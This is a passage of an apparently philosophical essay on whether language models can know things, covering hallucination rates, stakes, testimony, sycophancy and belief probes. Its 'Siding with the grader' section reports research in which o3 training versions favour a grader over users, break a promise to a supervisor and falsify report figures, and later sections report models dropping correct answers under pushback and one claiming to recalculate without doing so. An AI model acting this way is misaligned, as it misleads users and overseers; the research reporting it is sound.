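This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. In November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test, yet its hallucination rate was 59%. The firm's figures for other models that autumn ranged from about half down to a few per cent. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers:

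| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

These figures contradict the claim that a language model must always answer. A model has to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know", and training can make that response likely. The difference is also not a fixed trait of one company's models, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the first version of the test about a year earlier.

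But the hallucination rate does not show whether a model knows what it doesn't know. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and a small model called LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%. Conversely, suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. Under this test's scoring, it should answer them all. It would get about ten wrong and decline none, so its hallucination rate would be 100%.

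A model's error rate depends on what one counts. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which means that it answers about 12% of them incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because that rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the 21% of questions that it fails to answer correctly. Companies also publish their own figures, which can be much lower. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and a few hours later gave 2%.

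To find out how well a model monitors itself, one would have to make it answer the questions it had declined. Its refusals would be well informed if it got nearly all of those wrong and most of the questions it had chosen to answer right. If it did equally well on both sets, its refusals would reflect only caution, not an ability to tell which questions it could answer.

### Bluffing and confabulation in people

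Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare these failures with a person who monitors their own uncertainty and holds back, but real people often don't do this. Kalai and colleagues point out that students guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones because, as with models, guessing can raise their scores. Sounding sure can help outside exams too. In a mock-trial study that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, jurors judged more confident witnesses to be more credible and more expert. Jacomy and Borra add that people are often inconsistent without realising it, which is why researchers have several people classify the same data independently.

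People also confabulate, giving a false account without intending to deceive. Jon, the patient with amnesia who was sure he had taken the lift, did not notice that the memory was missing, so he gave the answer that was usually true. This is close to what Claude did when it wrongly credited Karpathy with a famous paper in his field. But Jon's confabulation came from brain damage and concerned events in his own life, while a model may confabulate about any subject.

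Jon still knew many facts, so someone can fail to notice their ignorance of some things and still know others. Radford's Albert thought his right answer was a guess. If he did know the date, then a person can know something without knowing that they know it. Likewise, a model that invents a paper by Karpathy may still know which sport Michael Jordan played, since it produces that answer from stored information about him rather than by guessing a likely sport.

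The person reading the answers is in a worse position, because if a model states its guesses in the same tone as its stored facts, the reader can't tell them apart without checking. The reader may then believe a true answer for no better reason than they would a false one. People also present guesses to each other as facts, but they often face consequences when caught. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone who makes up birthdays outside school will soon be embarrassed.

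## Practical stakes and caring about the truth

Some critics think language models can't know anything because they have nothing at stake. A person who makes up a birthday may be embarrassed, but a model loses nothing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, for example, include motivation and values among seven differences they see between human judgment and a model's output.

This objection can mean that a knower must care about the truth, that a knower must suffer if they are wrong, or that how much is at stake affects whether someone knows something. These claims are independent. A historian may care a great deal about the month a treaty was signed, even though a mistake would not harm her. A driver who has stopped caring whether his brakes work will still crash if they fail. And even if people need better evidence to know something when the stakes are high, they might still know many things they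 don't care about.

### Indifference to truth

In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true, whereas a liar tries to make people believe something the liar thinks is false. A student who hasn't done the reading is bullshitting when they write an essay that only has to sound informed, though some of it may be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that bullshitters may not deceive anyone about the facts or their own beliefs, but do deceive people about what they are up to.

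Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to say what is true, and any it does have come from its design, which they think aims at convincing rather than accurate text. They call the result "soft" bullshit because it requires no intention to mislead. They also suggest that, because ChatGPT's function is to seem like a person with beliefs and aims, it may produce "hard" bullshit, which does require such an intention. They admit that this suggestion depends on controversial views about the mind.

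A system can be accurate without intending to be. A thermometer has no intentions, but its readings are accurate because they depend on the temperature. Hicks, Humphries and Slater address a related problem, that a rock can't care about truth either and is obviously not a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of claims. This is a reason to be careful with the text, but it does not show whether the text depends on the facts.

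Their point about design has weakened since 2024, because developers now do much more training in which a program checks whether answers are correct. Some models also often decline questions they can't answer, unlike the bluffing student, who writes something for every question.

The argument also concerns what a speaker is doing, not what the speaker knows. A politician who tells voters whatever will please them may know exactly how large the budget deficit is. So even if all of ChatGPT's output were bullshit, that would not show that ChatGPT knows nothing.

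### How training could produce an aim

Cappelen and Dever reply that ChatGPT does aim at the truth. Most things that have a purpose got it from evolution or from a designer. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, and a juicer is for making juice because somebody designed it for that. A language model has no ancestors, and its developers write the training program but do not choose the weights. Cappelen and Dever argue that training can give a model aims much as evolution gives organs functions, since it keeps weights that score well and changes those that score badly. Most of the people who wrote the training text were trying to say true things, so a network that learned from their text would aim at the truth.

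If evolution gave hearts the job of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals survive, then training that scores a network only on predicting text gives it the job of predicting text, rather than telling the truth. The good intentions of the people who wrote the training text affect what it says, but the network is scored only on predicting that text, so it is also rewarded for repeating their mistakes.

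The argument is better suited to later training that rewards correct answers. Even there, the model is rewarded for answers that the grader (whatever process scores its output) accepts. A model could learn to give true answers or to give answers the grader will accept, and as long as the grader made no mistakes, nobody could tell from the answers which it had learned.

### Siding with the grader

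Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate a grader's wishes from other people's in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of generated documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, and a second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The team used documents because a model told the preferences in its prompt might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

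If R is the share of programs in which a copy uses style f, the simplest form of their measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

A model scores about 0 if it ignores both preferences, above 0 if it follows the grader's, and below 0 if it follows the users'.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, whether its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results changed comparatively little during training when the conflict did not involve the grader. The evidence for the shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

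Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
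| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore honest mostly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The team found a similar pattern in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify figures in a regulatory report.

These were unfinished versions of a 2025 model, so the percentages do not describe any released product. The method also made some errors. On three of four tests, it indicated that a different model, which the team had trained to please users, leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame that model's training more than the method. There are signs of similar behaviour in newer models. For example, Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was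 taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

Cappelen and Dever therefore seem to be right that training can give a model something like an aim. But the aim may be to satisfy the grader, and then the model's answers will be only as reliable as the grader's checks. This is a serious reason to doubt what a model writes, though a weaker reason to deny that it knows anything, because a model that falsifies a figure to satisfy the grader may, like the politician, have the true figure.

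### What living things need

The idea that a knower must suffer the consequences of its errors is central to enactivism, the view that minds develop from the ways living things keep themselves alive. Goddu and colleagues, two of whom are leading enactivists, write that people learn by making the differences they "need and want to make" in their lives as social, biological organisms.

Enactivists argue that a language model's answers are right or wrong only by its users' standards. A bacterium that swims towards sugar will die without food, so there is a right and a wrong way for it to swim even if nobody else sets a standard. By contrast, a model that answers that Hamburg is the capital of Germany continues as before, and only the user is worse off. If the model itself has nothing to get right or wrong, it cannot know anything.

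Cappelen and Dever reply that ChatGPT has goals, such as answering questions, and that things go worse for it when someone frustrates those goals, for instance by training it on misinformation. A critic might object that nothing changes for ChatGPT when it fails. Cappelen and Dever answer that a person's life can go worse even after death, if a project that mattered to them fails. This answer will persuade only readers who already accept that ChatGPT has goals in the way people do.

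A simpler reply is that an answer can be wrong without being bad for whoever gives it. "Hamburg" is the wrong answer to "What is the capital of Germany?" whether it comes from a student, a model or a misprinted guidebook. People also do not seem to need a personal stake in each thing they know. A retired astronomer might work out the mass of a distant star for her own amusement and tell nobody. If she did the work well and got the right answer, she knows the star's mass, even though she has no reputation to lose and feels no excitement about the result.

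Caring about the truth doesn't seem necessary for knowledge either. A tax adviser with severe depression may stop caring whether he is right about anything, but he still knows this year's tax rates. He may not bother to look up next year's, so over time he will know less. People also know many facts that nothing has ever depended on, such as the colour of a former neighbour's front door.

Enactivists can point out that the astronomer and the adviser are both living things whose needs helped give them the ability to learn. This is true, as it would be of any human example. But it supports a claim about where the ability to know things came from, and a system might have that ability without the same history. Birds can fly partly because their ancestors needed food and had to escape predators, whereas an aircraft flies without needing anything. Knowing may differ from flying in this respect,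 but enactivists would have to show why.

### The bank on Saturday

The remaining claim, called pragmatic encroachment, is that whether someone knows something depends on what is at stake. The usual examples are a pair of stories about a bank, which Keith DeRose introduced in 1992 and Jason Stanley developed in a 2005 book. Fantl and McGrath quote DeRose's original version in *Pragmatic Encroachment*. A man drives past his bank on a Friday, notices a long queue and suggests returning on Saturday. He was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and it was open. In one story, nothing important depends on when he deposits his money. In the other, a large and important cheque will bounce unless he deposits it before Monday. He has the same evidence in both, but he seems right to say in the first story that he knows the bank will be open, and right to say in the second that he doesn't know and had better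 make sure.

Stanley concluded that the man knows in the first story but not in the second. DeRose thinks the stakes change what the man means by "know", so he is applying a stricter standard when he says he doesn't know.

Fantl and McGrath argue in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology* that a person knows that p only if it is rational for them to act as if p. This principle does not depend on anyone's reaction to these stories. Fantl and McGrath support it with how people defend their actions. For example, someone who drives home the night before Thanksgiving without buying yams may explain, "I know we have them at home."

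Suppose the man's evidence makes it 95% likely that the bank will be open on Saturday. Queueing today would cost him time worth $20, and finding the bank closed tomorrow would cost him L dollars. Going home has the lower expected cost when

0.05 × L < 20

which means when L is less than $400. If a closed bank would cost him $50, the expected cost of going home is $2.50, so he should go home. If it would cost him $10,000, the expected cost is $500, so he should join the queue. It is then no longer rational for him to act as if the bank will be open, and by Fantl and McGrath's principle he doesn't know that it will be, although his evidence is the same. One could avoid this result by holding that knowledge always requires certainty, but then people would know very little.

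The main objection is that stakes have nothing to do with whether a belief is true. If Stanley is right, two people with the same evidence may differ in what they know, and a better-informed person may fail to know something just because she has more to lose. In *Knowledge, Practical Interests, and Rising Tides*, Grimm discusses the complaint that nobody can "know more by caring less". People need good evidence or a reliable source to know the answer even to questions they don't care about at all.

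Most people also don't react to the stories as Stanley expected. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019) gave each of 4,504 people in 15 countries one of the two stories. In both versions, the man claimed to know that the bank would be open. Among people who understood the stakes, 85% accepted his claim when little depended on it and 82% when a lot did. When asked whether he really knew or only thought he did, 63% and 58% respectively said he knew. Pinillos, in *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, cites other experiments in which stakes did affect people's answers. Surveys cannot refute Fantl and McGrath's principle, but these results weaken the case that rests on the stories alone.

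### When the user bears the cost

On Stanley's view, the stakes that count are the knower's own. Suppose a doctor and a language model have the same good evidence that two drugs are safe to take together, and a patient could die if they aren't. The doctor may not know that the drugs are safe, because she has a great deal at stake, while the model may know because it has nothing at stake. Pragmatic encroachment therefore doesn't support the idea that a knower must have something at stake, and if anything it makes knowing easiest for a system that doesn't.

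When people judge whether someone else knows something, they may be influenced by their own stakes rather than that person's. In another version of the story, Hannah has an urgent payment to make and asks Bill about the bank. Bill was there on a Saturday a couple of months ago, so he tells her it will be open on Saturday. Hannah tells her friend Sarah that Bill doesn't know. Bill has little at stake, so Hannah seems to apply a standard that fits her own situation.

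Grimm argues that the standard for knowledge can rise with the stakes for the person who holds the belief, the person judging it and certain other people. This view fits the question about the drugs best, because the patient has the most to lose even if a doctor asks the question and a model answers it. On Grimm's view, the same model with the same evidence might know the answer for the purposes of a pub quiz but not for those of a hospital.

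### Stakes as a reason to check

High stakes also lead people to inquire more carefully, which affects what they know on any theory of knowledge. Nagel argues in *Knowledge Ascriptions and the Psychological Consequences of Changing Stakes* that stakes influence whether people form a settled belief and how accurately they think. The man with the important cheque might stop being sure that the bank will be open. He would then not know it, simply because he no longer believed it.

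To test whether stakes are also part of knowing, we have to compare people who have equally good evidence and are equally confident. Rose and colleagues' stories come close, since the man has the same evidence and makes the same confident claim in both, and the stakes made a difference of only a few percentage points. This suggests that stakes mainly lead people to inquire more carefully. They also help people decide whether an answer is reliable enough to act on, which may be why saying that someone "doesn't really know" sounds so natural in a hospital.

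A model could be careful without having anything to lose. Training that penalises wrong answers heavily enough can teach it to answer only when it is very likely to be right, much as the man at the bank should go home only if he is sure enough, given what he could lose. Developers can also have a system search for evidence or repeat a calculation before it answers an important question.

But the system has to find out which questions are important. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together may be writing a detective novel, or may have just given both to a child. The wording can be identical in both cases, so the system cannot tell how much depends on the answer unless it asks or the user explains.

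## Testimony, challenge and correction by others

People learn most of what they know about medicine, history and the news from others, and could check only a little of it alone. Someone who asks a pharmacist whether two drugs are safe together can also ask how she knows, get a second opinion, and complain if she is wrong. Some philosophers therefore think knowledge is partly social, and that a knower has to be a source other people can question and correct.

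### Informants and indicators

In his 1990 book *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, Edward Craig asked why people have a concept of knowledge and answered that they need a way to pick out good informants. Someone who wants to find out whether there is a tiger nearby should ask the man up the tree, who can see further and has no reason to lie. Saying that the man knows is a way of recommending him as a person to ask.

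Being nearly always right about capital cities may not be enough for a model to deserve the same recommendation. Craig distinguished learning something because a person tells us from learning it by observing that person. For example, a visitor's wet coat shows us that it is raining, even if the visitor says nothing. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) uses this distinction to suggest that a language model may be only an indicator, like a reliable clock.

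On Robert Brandom's account, to assert something is to let other people rely on it and to take on a duty to give reasons if they challenge it. A parrot might squawk "red" at every red thing and never make a mistake, but it has taken on no such duty. A model can produce reasons, often good ones, but it is less clear that it has a duty to do so. If a user shows that a claim was baseless, the model may apologise and then make the same claim to the next user. A customer can hold the company behind the model responsible, but its staff have usually not seen the claim.

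### Giving and receiving testimony

People can learn something from a speaker who does not know it. Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects the theory of evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because she considers it her job. Her pupils come to know facts that she does not know, since she does not believe them. By the same reasoning, a reader could gain knowledge from a model that had none. However, the example is limited because the knowledge existed before the teacher passed it on. Biologists had established the facts, and she took them from good books.

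Almotahari argues that models cannot make assertions, meaning that they cannot pass on knowledge as people do when they give their word. He starts from Paul Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity in which speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A cooperative speaker respects the listener, in the sense of being disposed to consider the listener's aim and act on it. In a joint project, anyone who benefits from this respect must return it, or they are taking advantage. But people do not owe language models such respect. Almotahari concludes that models do not have it for people, and so are neither cooperative speakers nor able to assert anything.

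One could object that the disposition alone does not create a debt. A model that works out that a user needs a recipe without nuts, and answers accordingly, seems to have something close to the disposition, yet people may still owe it nothing. The conclusion is also narrow. Freiman and Miller had asked why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn the same thing. Almotahari can accept that passengers learn the gate number from the computer, since his claim is about how they learn it. The argument also does not show that a system that cannot assert knows nothing, because people who never speak to anyone can know a great deal.

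TsviBT makes a more practical argument in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, answer follow-up questions and let others trace the claim to its source. Suppose Bob and Carol both speak badly of Alice, and David believes them because they agree. If both relied on Eve, David has only one witness. A model's answer may combine many sources in a way that makes such tracing impossible.

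One commenter replied by describing two imaginary posts. The first contains an easily verified 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim in arithmetic. The second contains Vietnam War veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a model had written both, the number would keep its value but the accounts would be worthless. So the author matters most when readers cannot check a text. Other commenters disputed TsviBT's claim that no investigation lies behind a model's text, pointing out that GPT-5 could write code, look things up and correct itself.

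Receiving testimony involves judging whether the speaker is competent and sincere, and a listener can stop trusting someone who has lied. Training does not involve judging each document in this way. Reynolds therefore describes a model as inheriting the products of human testimony without having taken part in it. In a conversation, though, a model could assess what a user tells it, and researchers have tested how well models do this when the user disagrees with them.

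### Giving way under challenge

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten models, asked only "are you sure?", changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks. Other researchers traced sycophancy partly to training on human preferences, in which raters often reward agreement.

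Models differ widely in how often they change a correct answer when challenged. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the researchers swapped the options. Pushback with no content still changed the answers to 0.8% of these questions for Gemma 2 9B, 10.7% for Mistral 7B and 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

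A change of answer is not always a fault, since the first answer may have been wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore tried to separate correction from surrender in eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed the same question and answer with and without one line of pushback, and measured

effect = P(answer changes | pushback) − P(answer changes | no pushback)

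On moral questions, how often a model changed its answer depended on the kind of pushback. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 13.1 and 21.7 points, and a single sycophancy score would hide this difference.

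On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 70–91% of its replies to four of the six polite challenges, compared with 15% without pushback. About 85–94% of its recalculations after those challenges ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5, by contrast, mostly gave way without calculating, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one case, it had correctly worked through 54 rounds of a problem. When the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong answer. Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no intermediate reasoning, so they might do better at their usual settings.

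In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares true opinions to statues that run away unless someone ties them down, and says that working out the reasons for them ties them down. Sonnet's answers in this experiment fit that description of knowledge better than Haiku's. But having reasons can also make a mistake harder to correct. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet a derivation with an error in one round, it defended the resulting wrong answer against a user's doubts more than it defended the same wrong answer given without a derivation. Under two such challenges, it still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies, and abandoned a correct one in only 6% and 4%.

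Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated a user's disagreement from any answer the user supplied. The tests used small open models and short factual questions. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B, had 81 wrong answers that survived a first request to answer again. These are the shares that different responses repaired:

| What happened next | Errors repaired |
| --- | --- |
| The user kept asking again | 2 of 81 |
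| A new conversation | 0 of 81 |
| An option to decline | 0 of 81 |
| The user supplied the right answer | 75–95% |

When the models were given a sentence retrieved by a search program, they corrected 67–76% of such errors if the sentence contained the answer and at most 12% if it did not, by the study's main scoring method. But they also readily accepted plausible wrong answers. Because they were poor at telling right corrections from wrong ones, their accuracy after a challenge depended largely on the user's accuracy.

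### What correction requires

Reynolds gives a general account of what such a system lacks. He applies it to an arrangement, meaning a model together with any records, tools, sensors and people active in a given task. On his account, an output is answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

A model can inherit answerability from its training text. Over centuries, people corrected their claims about anatomy against real bodies, and a model trained on the resulting textbooks benefits from those corrections. Reynolds adds that the corrections must have been made against the facts and must survive training. A model trained on propaganda also learns from heavily edited text, but those edits were made to persuade people, not to match the facts. Answerability is live if a new mismatch between a claim and the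 facts can still change the output, for example through a search or a measurement.

Reynolds divides corrective control, the ability to detect and repair a new error, into five features. For example, a hospital system might list the maximum daily dose of a drug as 4 grams, which was correct until the regulator lowered the limit to 3 grams last week.

| Feature | How the system could have it | How it could lack it |
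| --- | --- | --- |
| Target access | A search of the regulator's database brings in the new limit | The system uses a copy from last month |
| Detectability | A checking program compares the answer with the current limit and registers a mismatch | The new limit is in the search results, but nothing compares it with the answer |
| Independence of the check | The program takes the limit directly from the database | The checker is a second copy of the model, which also recalls 4 grams |
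| Attribution | The alert identifies the maximum dose as the error | The alert is a general warning that something may be wrong |
| Effective uptake | The system changes the answer before a doctor prescribes the drug | The alert goes to an inbox that nobody opens |

The features must work together along one path, so if nobody reads the inbox, the other four achieve nothing. Each feature is also a matter of degree, and Reynolds rejects adding them into a single score.

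Independence is the easiest to overlook, because a checker's accuracy does not show whether its errors overlap with the model's. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and two checkers each judge 90% of the answers correctly. A checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's would miss 10 of the wrong answers and reject 90 right ones. A checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the model might miss 80 of the wrong answers and reject only 20 right ones. Reynolds gives the example of Anthropic's coding agent, which passes each proposed action to a separate classifier that can block it. The classifier screens actions for safety and does not check facts, and no one has measured how far its errors overlap with the agent's.

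The account also explains why the kind of training affects what a model is corrected towards. Training on people's ratings pushes a model towards answers they approve of, so Reynolds regards sycophancy as accurate tracking of the wrong target. Automatic checks correct a model against an independent standard, but only during training. A model that learned arithmetic from a checker cannot determine from its weights alone whether a figure published today is right.

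Reynolds predicts that each addition to a model will help with some tasks and leave others as they were:

| Arrangement | Where it should do well | Where it should remain weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | Stable facts that many texts agree on | Recent, obscure, observed or measured facts |
| With retrieval | Updated facts and facts with a written source | Questions that need an experiment or an observation |
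| With tools or code | Tasks where the right tool is used and its results guide revision | Cases with stale data, the wrong tool or tests that miss the error |
| With images, sound or sensors | Tasks where the input shows the relevant thing | Precise measurement and practical correction |

These predictions have not yet been tested. Reynolds proposes an experiment with two sets of medical questions, one that guidelines can answer and one that requires a measurement from the patient. Retrieval should help mainly with the first set, and a measuring tool should help mainly with the second. If retrieval helped equally with both, that would be evidence against the distinction between routes.

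The expected result would support the framework only modestly, because it also follows from the simpler idea that systems do better when they have the relevant information. Reynolds acknowledges this, and wants the framework to predict new combinations of tasks and tools better than that idea does, or to help people choose which tool to add.

Knowing a single fact also doesn't seem to require corrective control. A prisoner in solitary confinement has almost no way to discover new errors but still knows that Paris is in France.

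### Self-review and outside checks

If independence matters, a model should gain more from an outside check than from reviewing its own work. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two across arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. Self-review had mixed results and often made answers worse, while outside or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every comparison listed. However, some of the outside checks had an unfair advantage because they used a rule, unavailable to real users, that stopped the model once it reached the right answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also cautions that improvement after outside feedback does not show that a model can find its own mistakes.

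Self-review can still work. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models worked through problems in separate steps, which made faulty steps easier to find. They judged their own answers correctly 70–87% of the time, and their corrections fixed more answers than they broke. Over repeated rounds, however, they became worse at recognising the right answers among those still under review. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models became much better at checking their own solutions when trained to do so, and could then check other models' solutions too. A model may still miss errors that come from a false belief it holds throughout.

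### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest outside check is in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

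The result concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d),

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with 20 rows, each formula adds or subtracts about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A well-known shortcut computes the determinant in roughly n³ steps for n rows. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n.

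To check a proof in Lean, someone must write the theorem and every step in a formal language. A small core program then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, regardless of how plausible the step sounds or who wrote it. The core did not learn from text, so it does not share a model's blind spots. When a step fails, the error message points to a line that the model can rewrite. Mathematics thus meets Reynolds's conditions without observing the physical world.

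Lean cannot determine whether the formal theorem is the one people had in mind. If the formal definitions had allowed only additions, the theorem would have been trivially true, and Lean would have correctly accepted a worthless proof. Someone who understands the problem has to compare the definitions with the original problem and check that no one has added a convenient axiom. This takes far less work than checking a long proof line by line. People also have to work out why the theorem is true and what else the method might prove.

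A mathematician who accepts such a proof does not need to trust the model's word. The proof gives the reasons Brandom's account requires, and anyone can examine them, whether or not the model has a duty to defend them. The theorem is a counterexample to Hila's view of models as mere transmitters, since nobody had proved it before. It is harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to the model alone. If a model wrote ten attempted proofs equally confidently and Lean accepted one, the model and Lean together could distinguish a proof from a failed attempt, even if the model alone could not.

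### When readers stop checking

Proof checkers cannot test most of what people ask models about, so the last check is often the reader's own judgment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "epistemia" for when plausible language replaces that judgment, and the reader feels they have an answer without having weighed any evidence for it. The researchers argue that accurate answers do not remove the problem, because the reader has still skipped the evaluation. Hila worries that reliable answers will discourage people from trying to understand things for themselves.

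People often accept information without evaluating it, as when they read a train timetable, and come to no obvious harm. They can do this because the railway has checked the times and will hear about any errors. So it may be reasonable for readers to trust an answer they haven't checked if somebody else is checking, and the complaint against doing so is strongest when nobody is.

The main evidence offered for epistemia comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which had six models rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable. The models agreed with 85–97% of the "unreliable" ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news sites, but two of them, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, also rejected about a third of the sites that NewsGuard considered reliable. Gemini did nearly as well when given only a site's address as when given its home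 page (0.78 and 0.86 on a combined measure of accuracy), which suggests that it relied heavily on what it had stored about each site. People also judge a newspaper partly by its reputation, so this does not by itself distinguish Gemini from a human reader.

Quattrociocchi, who also worked on this study, described it in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* as presenting news sources to 50 people and six models. The published comparison was between the 50 people and only one system, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and covered 27 Italian news sites. Both followed the same procedure of choosing and ranking criteria, looking at the home page and up to two articles, and giving a verdict.

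The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini identified all the unreliable sites but was too strict, rejecting 77% of the sites that people had rated reliable. Both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, Gemini gave weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, while people paid more attention to tone and writing style.

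Loru and colleagues suggest that people put accuracy first because they reasoned about the content, while Gemini did so because of associations between words. The rankings were the same, so they cannot establish this difference. The researchers also cite the keywords that models gave to explain their ratings, but these are only indirect evidence of how a model reached a verdict. The study shows that a model and a group of people can use different criteria for the same task. However, its sample of 50 people and 27 sites is too small to support a general conclusion about human and machine judgment, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

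The study also did not test whether fluent answers make readers less careful, because the 50 people judged the sites themselves instead of reading a model's assessments. To test that, researchers would have to give people a model's answers and record how often they opened the sources. This matters for correction too, because for many questions the user is the only independent check on the answer.

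## Tests that separate having information from knowing

Checking an answer against a good source shows whether it is true, but not whether the model knew it, since a lucky guess could also be true. Researchers have to test for each part of knowing separately, and they disagree about what counts as failing these tests.

### Four standards for belief

Most accounts of knowledge require belief. Economists can measure how strongly a person believes something by paying for forecasts. In one scheme, the person states a probability of rain, x, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to earn $0.79 by saying so and only $0.70 by claiming to be certain of rain. This does not work on a language model, which cannot be paid and may not be motivated by money. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and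 Levinstein, 2024) therefore looks for beliefs in the model's internal activity, and proposes that a representation counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false, on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activity whether a sentence was true, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were right about common facts more than 80% of the time. But when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes were right only 40% to 60% of the time, even if they had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something other than truth that accompanied it in the original sentences.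 This is hard to prevent, because researchers can only test with settled facts, and most settled facts are also widely believed and easy to look up.

A representation is incoherent if it marks both a sentence and its negation as true, or if it changes when someone rewords the sentence without changing its meaning. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know whether the sentence is true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities a model assigns to the two should add up to 1. Coherence alone doesn't show that a representation tracks truth, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent.

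Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's beliefs to work for cities, numbers and people. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against this. The direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative statements. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity largely because it would let researchers read beliefs on new subjects, so failing this standard counts less against a model than failing the others. A model could track truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs, though they would be hard to find.

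The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing a model's internal state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model had been using this belief, it should stop recommending an umbrella on a rainy day. Real cases are harder to test, because the effect of a belief on the text depends on the model's aims. Accurate information about where the sights are would help a model mislead a tourist as well as guide one.

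A representation could meet all four standards and still be wrong about a particular fact, because the accuracy standard only requires it to be right about most sentences in a set. The standards therefore test whether a model believes something, which is only part of knowing it.

### One platypus and several verdicts

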